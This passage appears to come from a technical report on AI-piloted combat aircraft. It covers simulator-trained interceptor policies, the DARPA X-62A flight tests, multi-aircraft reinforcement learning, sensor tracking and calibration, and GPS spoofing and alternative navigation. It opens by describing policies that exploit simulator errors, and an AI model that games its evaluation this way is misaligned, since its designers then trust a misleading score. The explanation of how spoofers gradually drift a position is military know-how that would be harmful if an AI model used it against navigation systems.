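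Finally, a policy may exploit the simulator's errors. If a policy's true value is J and the simulator's error for that policy is ε, its simulated score is J + ε. Training selects for the highest score, so it favours policies with a large positive ε. If one manoeuvre is worth 0.7 and scores 0.7, while another is worth 0.6 but scores 0.8, training will settle on the second, even though it is worse. Better optimisation makes this more likely. The interceptor's policy could have exploited its simulator's lift formula, in which lift kept growing with the angle of attack, whereas a real wing stalls. The team added a penalty for large angles, which kept the policy in the range where the formula was roughly right.

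### Three remedies

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate by measuring the real aircraft and fitting the model to the results, a process called system identification. The interceptor's model fitted lift fairly well, with an R² of 0.80 on the best flight, where 1 is a perfect fit. It fitted side force poorly, with a best R² of 0.12, and the estimated effect of the rudder changed sign between flights. A fitted model is also reliable only for the conditions its flights covered. The team set a 25-degree limit on the policy's angle of attack largely because the test flights had hardly gone beyond that.

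Domain randomisation accepts that the model is wrong and varies it. Each simulated flight draws a different set of values ξ for properties such as mass and lift, and training looks for the policy π with the best average result:

max over π of E_ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

A policy that works across the whole range should also work on the real aircraft, provided the real values lie within that range. The interceptor team gradually widened the range from zero to 30 percent either side of its estimates. It also made the simulated camera lose the target for long stretches rather than single frames, which the tracking software could easily smooth over. In one real engagement the camera lost the target for 1.7 seconds, and the interceptor still reached it.

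A policy that must suit many possible aircraft flies more cautiously than one fitted to a single aircraft, and the team did not test whether it needed as much as 30 percent randomisation. Randomisation also covers only the factors its designers chose to vary. Training included missed detections but no false ones. On the first flight against a real drone, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, and the interceptor chased it normally.

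After the flights, the team discovered that a coding error had mixed two frames of reference in its simulator, making turns about twice as hard as in reality. The policy had still hit targets, which the team takes as evidence of robustness. It is some evidence, because the error was much larger than 30 percent. But the error was probably in the safer direction, since the policy had trained on a sluggish aircraft and then flew a more agile one.

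The remaining remedy is to fly the aircraft, compare the results with the simulation and change the software before the next flight. This catches errors nobody anticipated, but only those that the flights expose, and each new version needs checking before anyone can rely on it. The interceptor team trained more than 120 policies during the project and stopped training once one worked, so that all later flights would be comparable.

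### What the interceptor achieved

To separate flying from seeing, the team first used imaginary targets, which software inserted into the camera data at chosen coordinates.

| Target | Engagements | Counted as successes | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, stationary | 6 | 5 | Within a few metres |
| Imaginary, moving at 8 m/s | 8 | 4 | 0.3 m at best, at most 3 m |
| Real drone, taking evasive action | 6 | 3 | About 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 m, from video |

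In training, an interception meant coming within 3 metres. None of the three successes against the real drone met that standard according to video estimates, partly because the pilots took over to prevent a collision. The aircraft probably came closer on two of the passes than the images show, but the exact distances are unknown because the target's flight log was corrupted. The flights show that a network trained in a flawed simulator can steer a real aircraft close to an evading one. They don't establish how often it would succeed, because with three successes in six attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12 to 88 percent.

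The simulations give better statistics on distribution shift. The policy trained mostly on chases from behind, where it succeeded 83 percent of the time. Its success rate fell to 58 percent head-on and 47 percent at the worst angle. Part of the drop reflects a harder task, because pure pursuit, a classical rule that points the nose at the target, fell even further. The effect of distribution shift is clearer when the target's speed changes. Against a drone flying straight at 20 metres per second, faster than most of those in training, the learned policy succeeded 70 percent of the time and pure pursuit 92 percent. The learned policy did better against manoeuvring targets, by 78 percent to 62, but the team never flew the classical rules on the real aircraft, so it is unclear whether that lead would hold outside the simulator.

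### A fighter as a flying laboratory

The X-62A VISTA let DARPA change software between flights on a full-size fighter. It is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to imitate the handling of other aircraft, and an upgrade before the trials also allowed it to run learned agents. DARPA had intended to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), skipping that stage saved a year or more.

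The first flights under Air Combat Evolution (ACE) were in December 2022. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied agents, which fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons while a safety pilot was on board. The programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not give details, so outsiders cannot tell whether aerodynamics, delays or something else caused the differences.

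By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 flights for the programme. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the flights fell into three test periods and that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. That total shows how fast the team could work, but it is a poor measure of how much the agents improved. A neural network's skill lies in its trained weights, and many of the changed lines may belong to the conventional software around it.

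Preparing for a flight still took much longer than a day. Search, a test pilot, describes months of planning with dozens of organisations. Each team tested its agent in software and then on the aircraft's hardware before flying it. A team from the Air Force and MIT needed six months to train a new type of network and get it into the air, which was fast for the programme. The agents' observations and actions were also fixed in advance, so the teams could not use the flights to explore what an agent should observe.

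In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the crews progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second from collision. The safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights. In AlphaDogfight, Falco won its head-on passes at a much closer distance than 2,000 feet. The safety rules made this a different contest from the simulated one, so the flights could not show whether Falco's tactic would work with real aircraft.

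The Pentagon did not say who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that DARPA had briefed him on contests between crewed and uncrewed fighters in which the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". After flying in the X-62A in May 2024, he called the contest with an experienced pilot "roughly an even fight", as Browne and colleagues note. He gave no scores with either remark, and the two may describe different tests. DARPA's programme page, *ACE*, reports further flights in 2024 but not how many. The public evidence that the AI can manoeuvre safely is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can win.

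### The corrected account of Kendall's flight

Kendall sat in the front seat on 2 May 2024 while the X-62A manoeuvred against another aircraft. The Air Force initially reported that neither he nor the safety pilot had touched the controls "throughout the entire test flight". Browne and his co-authors, while researching their article, told the service's press office that this was wrong, and the office corrected it. The current version, Hatch and Kozaitis's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, limits the claim to "several test runs against an adversary aircraft". The same writers' *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, on another Air Force website, still has the original wording.

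The learned agent was active only during limited parts of the flight. According to Browne and colleagues, the X-62A could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the fight, end it safely, return or land by itself. The other aircraft also had to send it accurate, uninterrupted information about its own position. The corrected press release does not mention this data feed. Search estimates that the feed contained fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might produce megabits every second for the aircraft to interpret.

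Most items on the list matter less in 2026 than they did then, because separate flight autonomy now handles them on aircraft such as the YFQ-44A. The serious limitation is the data feed, which gave the agent on a real F-16 the same advantage the AlphaDogfight agents had. ACE therefore tested whether learned manoeuvring would still work with real aerodynamics and delays, but not whether an agent could fight with the information a fighter actually has.

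### From one special aircraft to a small fleet

The Air Force's next testbeds are closer to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had fitted the jet with a kit from the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme. The kit connects the agent to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the jet's core software. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a single switch. Stassis reports that the modified aircraft began flying in June, after months of ground tests and simulation work dating back to 2024, and that the agent took control a month later.

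VENOM covers a group of F-16s, so several can eventually fly together and tests can continue when one is in maintenance. It could also remove the data feed. Search describes a plan to build the agent's observations instead from the jets' own sensors, which may include radar, an infrared search and track system, and a receiver that warns of enemy radar. DARPA's announcement confirms that the kit automates sensors as well as flight controls. The announcement gives no opponents, scores or examples of an agent fighting with sensor data, so for now it is evidence only that the kit works.

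The F-16s will be used in the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, AIR's manager, Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, describes a plan to progress from flying single aircraft to flying groups. DARPA expects the work to help human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft, including CCAs. Highland's predecessor, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform and deserve trust in the confusion of modern war.

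### Why longer range is harder to learn

Unlike an AlphaDogfight agent, an aircraft fighting beyond visual range receives observations that leave out much of the state of the fight, a condition mathematicians call partial observability. A radar contact may vanish because the enemy has turned, descended or started jamming, and the right response differs in each case. The best action can therefore depend on the whole history of observations, so the policy needs some form of memory. Partial observability also slows learning, because the same observation can precede a win in one simulated fight and a loss in the next.

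The second difficulty is the delay before any reward. In one simulation in *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), an AIM-120 missile fired from 16 nautical miles took 28 or 36 seconds to hit, depending on its guidance. At PHANG-MAN's 50 decisions a second and discount factor of 0.99, the reward for a hit 28 seconds away would keep less than a millionth of its value. Raising the factor to 0.999, as the interceptor team did, would leave about 25 percent, although counting distant rewards more heavily tends to make estimates of them noisier. Sun and Tan's agents decide only once every 0.4 seconds, so the 28-second flight covers 70 decisions and even a factor of 0.99 preserves about half the value.

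Any of those 70 decisions might have caused the result. The aircraft may have fired at a good moment and then turned away too soon, or fired badly and been lucky. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and it is harder with teammates. Suppose one aircraft draws the enemy's attention, a second supplies the radar track, a third fires and a fourth contributes nothing. If all four share the reward for the kill, training reinforces the fourth's inaction. Rewarding only the shooter gives the first two no incentive to help. The aircraft are also all learning at the same time, so a tactic that worked earlier in training may fail once teammates change their behavior.

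A common compromise is to give the critic more information than the pilots. During training, the critic receives the state of the entire fight and estimates how well it was going before an action, which removes some of the effect of luck from the assessment of that action. Each aircraft's policy receives only what that aircraft would observe, and the critic is not needed in flight. Selmonaj and colleagues train their commander policies this way. Each commander observes its own aircraft, the two nearest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft.

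The commander's reward gives an aircraft up to 5 points for destroying an opponent, with more for attacking from behind, and deducts 5 if the aircraft crashes or is shot down. Each aircraft earns its own score, so there is no shared score to divide among the team. However, an aircraft earns nothing directly for distracting an enemy while a teammate attacks, so the reward does little to encourage useful divisions of labour, though the agents may still learn them.

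The win rates of 83 to 90 percent are also less impressive than they look because the opponents had no commander responding to the fight. The enemy aircraft used skilled flying policies from the same training but chose among them at random, attacking 70 percent of the time, manoeuvring for position 20 percent and defending 10 percent. The result is good evidence that choosing the right behaviour at the right moment beats choosing by chance, but much weaker evidence of how the method would perform in a battle between two coordinated teams. The fights also used only guns at close range, so they did not test the method with the missile delays described above.

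BVR Sim includes missiles and radars but simplifies the flying. At each decision, the policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed and whether to fire, from 4,050 possible combinations. Conventional controllers designed for each type of aircraft then work the stick and throttle. A policy trained only on the F-16 flew four other types without retraining and won 45.5 percent of its fights on average, in large part because the controllers hid the differences in handling. Putting learned tactics above conventional flight software on a real CCA should similarly narrow the aerodynamic part of the sim-to-real gap, but it would not address errors in the simulated radar or missile.

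The simulator also chooses the target and weapon whenever the policy decides to fire, so the policy does not have to solve one of the hardest problems in team combat, which is how several aircraft avoid shooting at the same enemy while another goes free. Sun and Tan kept the lower-level controls so that later researchers can add this problem. Simulation speed is less of an obstacle. On a desktop computer, a single program simulated a one-against-one fight about 104 times faster than real time and a ten-against-ten fight about 22 times faster, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

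### Whether peacetime can supply the data

Browne and colleagues argue that peacetime cannot supply the right training data, partly because real air combat has become so rare. The last two documented American kills of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Much of the military's other data is secret, scattered, unlabelled or out of date, and large exercises such as Red Flag produce far too little. They reject simulation as a substitute because the interaction of radio waves, materials, sensors and data links is extremely hard to model, and because a simulator contains only what its designers already know. In their view, domain randomisation adds more data but does not add the enemy's inventions.

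Browne and his co-authors also point out that learned systems cope badly with small changes. In a 2021 study, the accuracy of breast cancer detection software fell from 93 to 70 percent when researchers moved it to another hospital, although they had tried to keep all relevant conditions the same. Instructors teach human pilots to deal with situations they have never seen, whereas Browne and his co-authors believe that current algorithms can only recombine their training data.

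Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem. A policy that learns by trial and error does not need records of past wars, because it generates its own experience, as Falco did. The ACE agents also trained in simulation, and they flew a real F-16 through dogfights without a safety pilot having to intervene. The shortage of combat records was no barrier for close-range manoeuvring, because the physics of an F-16 is the same in peace and war and engineers can measure it at any time.

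Self-play supplies the opponents in the same way, but it explores only strategies that the simulator's rules allow. At best it finds one that no opponent could exploit under those rules, and practical training methods do not guarantee even that. If the enemy's missile flies 20 percent further than intelligence officers believed, the learned pilot will have practised the wrong escape distance millions of times. Designers can cover that error by randomising the missile's range in the simulator, but they cannot do the same for a kind of jamming that nobody has thought of.

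The data argument is therefore much stronger beyond visual range than in a dogfight. At long range the outcome depends on the enemy's radar, missiles and electronic warfare, which the simulator must model but friendly engineers cannot measure. Sun and Tan call their missile comparison a sanity check and do not claim that it validates a real weapon. The Air Force's secret simulators presumably model American equipment much better, but they too must rely on estimates for a new enemy system.

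Browne and his colleagues go too far, though, when they treat any departure from the training data as likely to cause failure, because the interceptor did generalise to some unfamiliar conditions. It coped with a large error in its turning physics but succeeded much less often when it approached from unfamiliar angles. In two flights against imaginary targets it turned away, probably because its tracking software had produced distances far outside the training range. The size of an error was a poor guide to its effect, which makes the problem hard to manage.

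Human pilots face the same shortage of data. Almost no American fighter pilot today has shot down a crewed aircraft, and they too prepare with simulators, exercises and estimates of enemy equipment. Browne and his co-authors would answer that people notice when a situation makes no sense and improvise. This is probably true of good pilots, but the article contains no measurements comparing them with learned agents in the same unexpected situations.

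VENOM could test whether agents cope worse than human pilots with unfamiliar combat conditions. DARPA could freeze an agent after training, let a separate team choose opponents' tactics and jamming that the developers had not seen, and have human pilots fly the same fights with the same sensors. If the agent lost much more of its performance than the pilots did, the case for keeping it out of combat would be strong. If both lost about the same, the shortage of wartime data would be a reason for caution about the pilots' preparation as well as the agent's, and a weaker reason to restrict only the agent.

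## How one aircraft finds its targets and its own position

Most of the learned pilots described so far received the opponent's exact position, either from a simulator or over a radio link from the opponent. In combat, an aircraft has to work out that position from its own sensors and keep track of its own position, even when an enemy interferes with satellite navigation. Engineers usually handle both problems with a Kalman filter, which combines an uncertain prediction with an uncertain measurement.

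### What the sensors measure

Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. An echo that takes 200 microseconds to return comes from 30 kilometres away. The target's motion also shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect), which gives its closing speed. Radar measures direction less exactly. An error of a fifth of a degree makes a target 50 kilometres away appear about 175 metres to one side of its true position.

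The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a stealthy shape that reflects a sixteenth as much energy halves the range at which a radar can detect it. The radar can also miss a target flying at right angles to its beam, because the target's echo has the same Doppler shift as the ground below and the software may discard both. An enemy can also jam the radar, and its pulses reveal the aircraft that sends them. The target can often detect the radar first, because the pulses only have to reach the target, while the echo has to travel back as well.

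An infrared search and track system (IRST) avoids that problem because it transmits nothing. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* says that an IRST is also immune to radio jamming and especially useful against aircraft designed to hide from radar. An IRST measures direction well, and an error of one milliradian is only 50 metres at 50 kilometres. Distance is harder to judge, because a bright source far away can look the same as a faint one nearby. The aircraft can estimate distance by turning and measuring how the target's direction changes, but this takes time and works badly if the target also turns. Cloud and humid air absorb infrared light, and sunlit cloud edges can produce false detections.

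A radar-warning receiver picks up enemy radar signals, so it cannot detect an aircraft that keeps its radar off. It measures the signals' frequency, pulse timing and direction, though the direction is often accurate only to within several degrees. The pulse pattern can reveal the type of radar and so, probably, the type of aircraft carrying it. Signal strength is a poor guide to distance because the power of the enemy's transmission is unknown.

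Cameras show enough detail to recognise an aircraft by its shape, but only at short range. If each pixel covers a tenth of a milliradian, a 15-metre fighter 20 kilometres away spans seven or eight pixels. Darkness, haze, cloud and glare shorten that range further.

### From detection to track

Every sensor's output contains noise, so the software reports a detection only where the signal exceeds a threshold. Suppose a radar divides its field of view into a million cells by direction, distance and speed, and noise alone crosses the threshold in one cell in a million. Each scan will produce about one false detection. A higher threshold would remove most of these but would also lose faint targets, which are often the distant ones a pilot most wants to find. Designers often keep the threshold fairly low and have the software start a track only when detections recur in a plausible place, for example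 in three scans out of five.

Before using a new scan, the tracker predicts where each known target should now be. If the last estimate put an aircraft 41,000 metres away and closing at 250 metres per second, the predicted range four seconds later is 40,000 metres. The target may have turned or changed speed since the last estimate, so the tracker increases the uncertainty. In this example, the predicted range now has a standard deviation of 200 metres.

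The tracker must then decide which detection, if any, belongs to the track, a step called data association. Suppose the standard deviation of the range error is 200 metres for the prediction and 100 metres for the radar. The gap between prediction and reading should then have a standard deviation of √(200² + 100²), or about 224 metres. A typical rule accepts any detection within three standard deviations of the prediction, here about 670 metres either side. Engineers call this region the gate.

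When a reading passes, the Kalman filter updates the estimate. Let P be the variance of the prediction (the square of its standard deviation), R the variance of the reading, x the predicted range and z the measured one. The update is:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K · (z − x)

new variance = (1 − K) · P

The gain, K, is how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the reading, as a fraction of the gap between them. With P at 40,000 and R at 10,000, K is 0.8. If the radar measures 40,300 metres, the estimate moves four-fifths of the way there from the predicted 40,000 metres, to 40,240 metres. The new variance is 0.2 × 40,000 = 8,000, so the standard deviation is about 89 metres. The new estimate is more precise than either the prediction or the reading because their errors are independent and partly cancel.

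The uncertainty grows again before the next scan. If the target's possible manoeuvres add a variance of 32,000 square metres, the standard deviation returns to 200 metres and the cycle repeats. A real tracker applies the same method to position and velocity in three dimensions, using matrices instead of single numbers. A series of range readings also corrects the estimated speed, because a target that is repeatedly closer than predicted must be approaching faster than estimated.

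The aircraft uses other evidence to identify a target. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that reply to coded radio signals, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. The tracker can add evidence from the target's shape on camera, where it came from, and the type of radar it is using. It then attaches the probability of each possible identity to the track.

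### A reading on the wrong track

The new variance does not depend on the reading z, so the filter's uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether z came from the right aircraft or the wrong one.

Suppose the tracked aircraft is at 40,000 metres, but the radar misses it on one scan and detects its wingman at 40,500. The wingman's detection is inside the gate, so the tracker accepts it. The estimate moves to 40,400 metres, with a stated standard deviation of 89. The error is 400 metres, about four and a half standard deviations. If the filter's assumptions held, an error that large would occur less than once in 100,000 updates.

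The mistake can also repeat. If the two aircraft keep their distances and the radar detects both on the next scan, the wingman will be 100 metres from the prediction and the right aircraft 400 metres from it. A tracker that picks the nearest detection will pick the wingman again. The track is now smooth and precise, but it follows the wrong aircraft and assigns it any identity established earlier. If the first aircraft was hostile and the second friendly, the display shows the friendly aircraft as hostile.

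More careful trackers allow for the chance that a reading came from something other than the target. In the same example, a tracker that gave the doubtful reading a 50 percent chance of not coming from the target would average the two outcomes and put the target at 40,200 metres, with a standard deviation of 253 metres, larger than before the scan. The true position would be within one standard deviation of the estimate. Multiple hypothesis tracking instead keeps several versions of the track and drops the unlikely ones as later scans arrive. The number of versions grows quickly in a crowded sky, so the software has to discard some early, and it may discard the right one.

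Both methods need reasonable estimates of several quantities, including the chance that the radar will miss a target and the expected number of false detections. Engineers can measure these in peacetime, but an enemy can change them by jamming or flying in tight formation.

### Learned models and their confidence

The tracking mathematics above is conventional and decades old, and machine learning is mostly used before and after it. A neural network may find aircraft in camera or infrared images, classify them by type, or recognise a radar from its pulses. Learned detectors can find faint patterns that hand-written rules miss, but they also make mistakes of their own, such as the one that sent the Dutch interceptor after a bird or another aircraft.

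Fusion needs a probability from these models as well as a label. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 90 percent of the aircraft it labels "hostile, 90 percent" are hostile. Calibration differs from accuracy. A classifier that is correct 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is calibrated, though mediocre. One that is correct 90 percent of the time and always reports 99.9 percent confidence is more accurate but can do more damage in a fusion system.

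Suppose a contact is initially equally likely to be hostile or friendly. An emitter-recognition network classifies it as hostile with 99 percent confidence, or odds of 99 to 1. A camera network classifies it as friendly with 90 percent confidence, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is friendly. If the two sources are independent, fusion divides 99 by 9 to get odds of 11 to 1, so the contact is 92 percent likely to be hostile. Now suppose the first network is overconfident and is right only 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 99 percent. Its true odds are 4 to 1, which makes the combined odds 4 to 9, so the contact is probably friendly, with a 31 percent chance of being hostile.

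The Kalman filter has the same problem. Suppose a learned sensor measures range with a true standard deviation of 400 metres but reports 50. When the filter combines this measurement with the earlier prediction, which has a standard deviation of 200 metres, the gain is 0.94 and the calculated standard deviation is 49 metres. The actual standard deviation is 377 metres, nearly twice that of the prediction alone. If the sensor had reported 400, the gain would have been 0.2 and the standard deviation would have fallen slightly, to 179 metres.

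*NGPS* (2026), a drone navigation system, finds its position by using a neural network to match features in pictures from a downward-facing camera to satellite images. For each match, the network's confidence and two geometric checks set the value of R in the fusion filter, so a doubtful match moves the estimate less. This reduced the typical position error by 11 percent compared with a fixed R. The gain is modest and comes from small drones flying 60 to 150 metres above the ground, but the same mechanism would apply to a target sensor on a fighter.

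Engineers can correct much of a network's overconfidence after training. In a common method, temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw score s by a constant T before turning it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

With T = 1, a score of 4.6 gives 99 percent. With T = 3.3, it gives 80 percent. Engineers choose T by comparing confidence with results on examples kept out of training, so a value fitted to clear peacetime recordings may be wrong in rain or jamming. No value of T helps when the contact is of a type that was not in the training data. A standard classifier divides 100 percent among the types it was trained on, so it may classify a new enemy drone as an old one with high confidence. Deliberate attempts to fool classifiers are a separate and harder problem.

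### The HAVE HEAT flights

In April 2026 the X-62A, the F-16 testbed used in DARPA's dogfights, flew with a learned agent that used data from a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, all against a live T-38, a small supersonic jet trainer. The Air Force Test Pilot School ran the programme, called HAVE HEAT.

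The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared search and track system that crewed American fighters already use. The pod tracked the T-38 and sent its data to the agent, which steered the X-62A into what Lockheed Martin calls a tactical intercept position. The intercept required no radar, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. Integration and ground testing took three months.

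The pod did the tracking and the agent decided how to fly in response, which affects what the flights prove. The company describes the infrared data as classified and has not explained how the agent obtained the distance to the T-38, which a passive sensor measures poorly. The pod or other software on board may have estimated the distance from changes in the direction to the T-38, or the agent may have relied mainly on angles to fly the intercept. New Atlas describes the data as noisy, as one would expect from a real sensor, but no public account gives the size of the errors.

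Before these flights, General Atomics and the Air Force had used the same pod on an MQ-20 Avenger drone to detect and track targets, according to TWZ. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that earlier autonomy tests had relied more heavily on simulated target information. HAVE HEAT advanced on them by having a learned agent fly a fighter on live sensor data, so any error in the track affected the intercept.

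### The perception argument

Perception is the first of the three barriers that Browne and colleagues describe. The officers write that no trustworthy picture of the battle exists. Displays show friends as enemies and enemies as friends, show tracks where nothing is flying, and miss objects that are there. Pilots piece together what is happening from conflicting sources and can tell when the information has become unreliable.

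The officers' evidence that machines cannot do this comes mainly from cars. They cite a 2023 survey that found fault with every part of self-driving perception in bad conditions, including the sensors, the fusion software and the AI. They also describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a tractor-trailer. A person could have seen the trailer for five seconds before the collision, but the car neither braked nor steered. The agents in AlphaDogfight and Air Combat Evolution never had to find their opponents, but "in combat, adversaries will not provide high-quality feeds of their positions", the officers write. They therefore consider those contests more like a video game than a tactical test.

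The statement that demonstrations bypass perception was fair when the article appeared in 2025, at least for the two programmes it discusses, but it no longer describes the state of testing. In HAVE HEAT, the agent worked from an infrared sensor that squadrons already use and that measures any warm aircraft, friendly or not.

The rest of the argument mostly holds. The target was a single friendly jet taking part in a planned test. Neither Lockheed Martin nor Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions jamming, decoys, evasive flying or a second aircraft that the pod could have confused with the T-38. With only one aircraft in view, a wrong association of the kind described above could arise only from a false detection. The agent also did not have to work out whether the T-38 was hostile.

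The accounts do not include the number of failed attempts. If all 27 attempts succeeded and were independent, one could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate under those conditions was above 89 percent. But repeated runs against the same type of aircraft on eight flights are unlikely to be independent, and the conditions were easier than combat.

The comparison with cars is weaker than the officers suggest. A street contains thousands of objects that a camera must separate, whereas an aircraft at altitude is often the only warm object against a cold sky. The difficulty in air combat comes mostly from distance and from an enemy who hides, so failures on city streets are poor evidence that air combat will be either easier or harder. The officers make a stronger point when they say that little research exists on how well image classifiers work with military sensors, and that labelling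 objects correctly is still far short of understanding a tactical situation.

The article overstates the difference between humans and machines when it calls it a distinctly human ability to recognise that one does not understand a situation and then look for more information. A tracker's standard deviation measures its uncertainty and grows from 200 to 253 metres after a doubtful reading. A programmer can make the aircraft switch on its radar when that figure passes a limit. However, the tracker cannot detect that its assumptions have failed. The filter that follows the wrong wingman reports 89 metres, which does not reveal the error. An experienced pilot might notice that the aircraft was in the wrong place for its mission. The article asserts that pilots do so reliably under jamming but does not measure it.

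The Test Pilot School could measure part of this easily. The T-38 presumably records its own position by satellite, so engineers can compare each track's actual error with its stated error. If the stated errors are accurate, about 68 percent of range errors should fall within one stated standard deviation. A second jet crossing close to the first would test association, and a third that the agent should leave alone would test identification. Kohler reports that the next phase of upgrades gives the X-62A a PhantomStrike radar. Later flights could then also test whether combining radar and infrared data reduces the actual errors or only the stated ones.

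### Inertial drift and false satellites

An aircraft can intercept a target with only a rough idea of its own position, because its sensors measure the target's position relative to the aircraft. It needs to know its own position to follow an order that contains coordinates, stay out of forbidden airspace, share tracks with other aircraft and get home. It also needs to know its heading, because an error of half a degree would place a target 50 kilometres away about 440 metres from the target's true position on the map.

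An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up to obtain speed, direction and position. It needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it. But it adds up its errors too. A constant acceleration error b produces, over the first several minutes, a position error of

½ · b · t²

An accelerometer error of one ten-thousandth of gravity, which would be good for an instrument at switch-on, produces a position error of about 44 metres after five minutes and 180 metres after ten. On longer flights the position error follows a more complicated pattern, and the gyroscopes' errors matter more. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) reports that a navigation-grade inertial system on an instrumented Cessna was off by between 92 and 2,203 metres at the start of the flight segments it used.

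Satellite navigation normally corrects this drift. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites and calculates the one position and clock setting that fit them all. The signals arrive with only roughly a tenth of a millionth of a billionth of a watt of power. A 10-watt jammer 50 kilometres away, with a clear line of sight, delivers several thousand times as much to a simple antenna. Military receivers use antennas that suppress signals from the jammer's direction, so jamming them takes more power.

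A jammed receiver usually stops giving a position, so the aircraft can at least detect the problem. Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver continues to give a position that looks normal. A timing error of one microsecond in a signal changes a measured distance by 300 metres. The navigation filter's gate rejects sudden jumps in position, so a careful spoofer first matches the real signals and then shifts the position gradually. At one metre per second, the reported position is 600 metres off after ten minutes. The filter allows for inertial drift at a similar rate, so it may treat the growing disagreement as inertial error and wrongly adjust the inertial system.

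The US military's M-code is a GPS signal encrypted to make it much harder to forge. An enemy without the key cannot generate it, but can still jam it or record and rebroadcast it. Mutz, Moore and Bush, in *Rapid Integration, Enhanced Accuracy*, report Air Force demonstration flights of new combined satellite and inertial units, most of them using M-code. With satellite input turned off, one unit's inertial position was more accurate than the programme's specification required, and another unit stayed accurate using only a camera system and its inertial sensors. The paper gives no error in metres for either unit.

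### Finding a position without satellites

The oldest kind of map matching uses terrain. A radar altimeter measures the height of the ground along the flight path, and software looks for the same profile on an elevation map. This works well over hills but poorly over plains or sea, and the altimeter has to transmit radio signals. Image matching, used in *NGPS*, compares camera pictures with stored satellite photographs. It transmits nothing and can be very accurate, but it needs a recognisable view of the ground, which a jet above cloud or open water does not have.

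Celestial navigation calculates an aircraft's position from the directions of stars, the exact time and the direction of vertical. The measurements must be very precise, because an error of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) shifts the calculated position by about 31 metres. Cloud can block the view of the stars, though much less often for a jet at high altitude than for a low-flying aircraft.

Two unrelated technologies are called "quantum". The first is an improved inertial sensor. Boeing's *Beyond GPS* (2025) describes flying a unit that measures acceleration and rotation by atom interferometry. Laser pulses split and recombine the matter waves of atoms in free fall, and any acceleration a shifts the resulting interference pattern in proportion to a·T², where T is the time between pulses. Atoms of one kind are identical and do not wear out, so the sensor should drift less than a mechanical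 one. Its remaining errors still accumulate, so an aircraft can fly longer between position fixes but still needs them.

The second is the quantum magnetometer, which uses atoms to measure the strength of a magnetic field. Rocks in the Earth's crust vary the field by roughly 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, on top of a main field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. A magnetic navigation system records these small variations along the route and matches them to a map. It works at night and above cloud, and an enemy would struggle to jam it. The map also stays accurate over time. In the Cessna data, it differed from the measured field by 3.2 nanotesla on a 2020 flight and by 3.4 nanotesla when the same path was flown 18 months later.

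The main difficulty is the aircraft's own magnetism, which can be 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the variations used for navigation. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that estimates the aircraft's magnetic field and position together, without special calibration manoeuvres. This would suit a CCA, whose magnetism changes when it releases a missile, but the evidence on changing payloads comes from simulation. The researchers work for Q-CTRL, the Australian company that makes the system, and tested it on a Cessna in February 2025, flying more than 6,700 kilometres.

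The best reported error, 22 metres after 365 kilometres, came from a run in which the system also received the aircraft's velocity in three dimensions. According to the paper, an aircraft with no satellite navigation would have only its airspeed, and using airspeed instead, the system was off by 515 metres. The inertial system used for comparison was off by 19.3 kilometres, about 38 times as much, which is surprisingly bad for such a good instrument. Gyroscope drift at the top of its specified range, 0.01 degrees per hour, would account for only about 1.1 kilometres in an hour. Much of the rest probably came from wind, because airspeed measures motion through air that is itself moving. The 515-metre error is therefore a more useful measure of the system than the 38-fold improvement over the inertial one.

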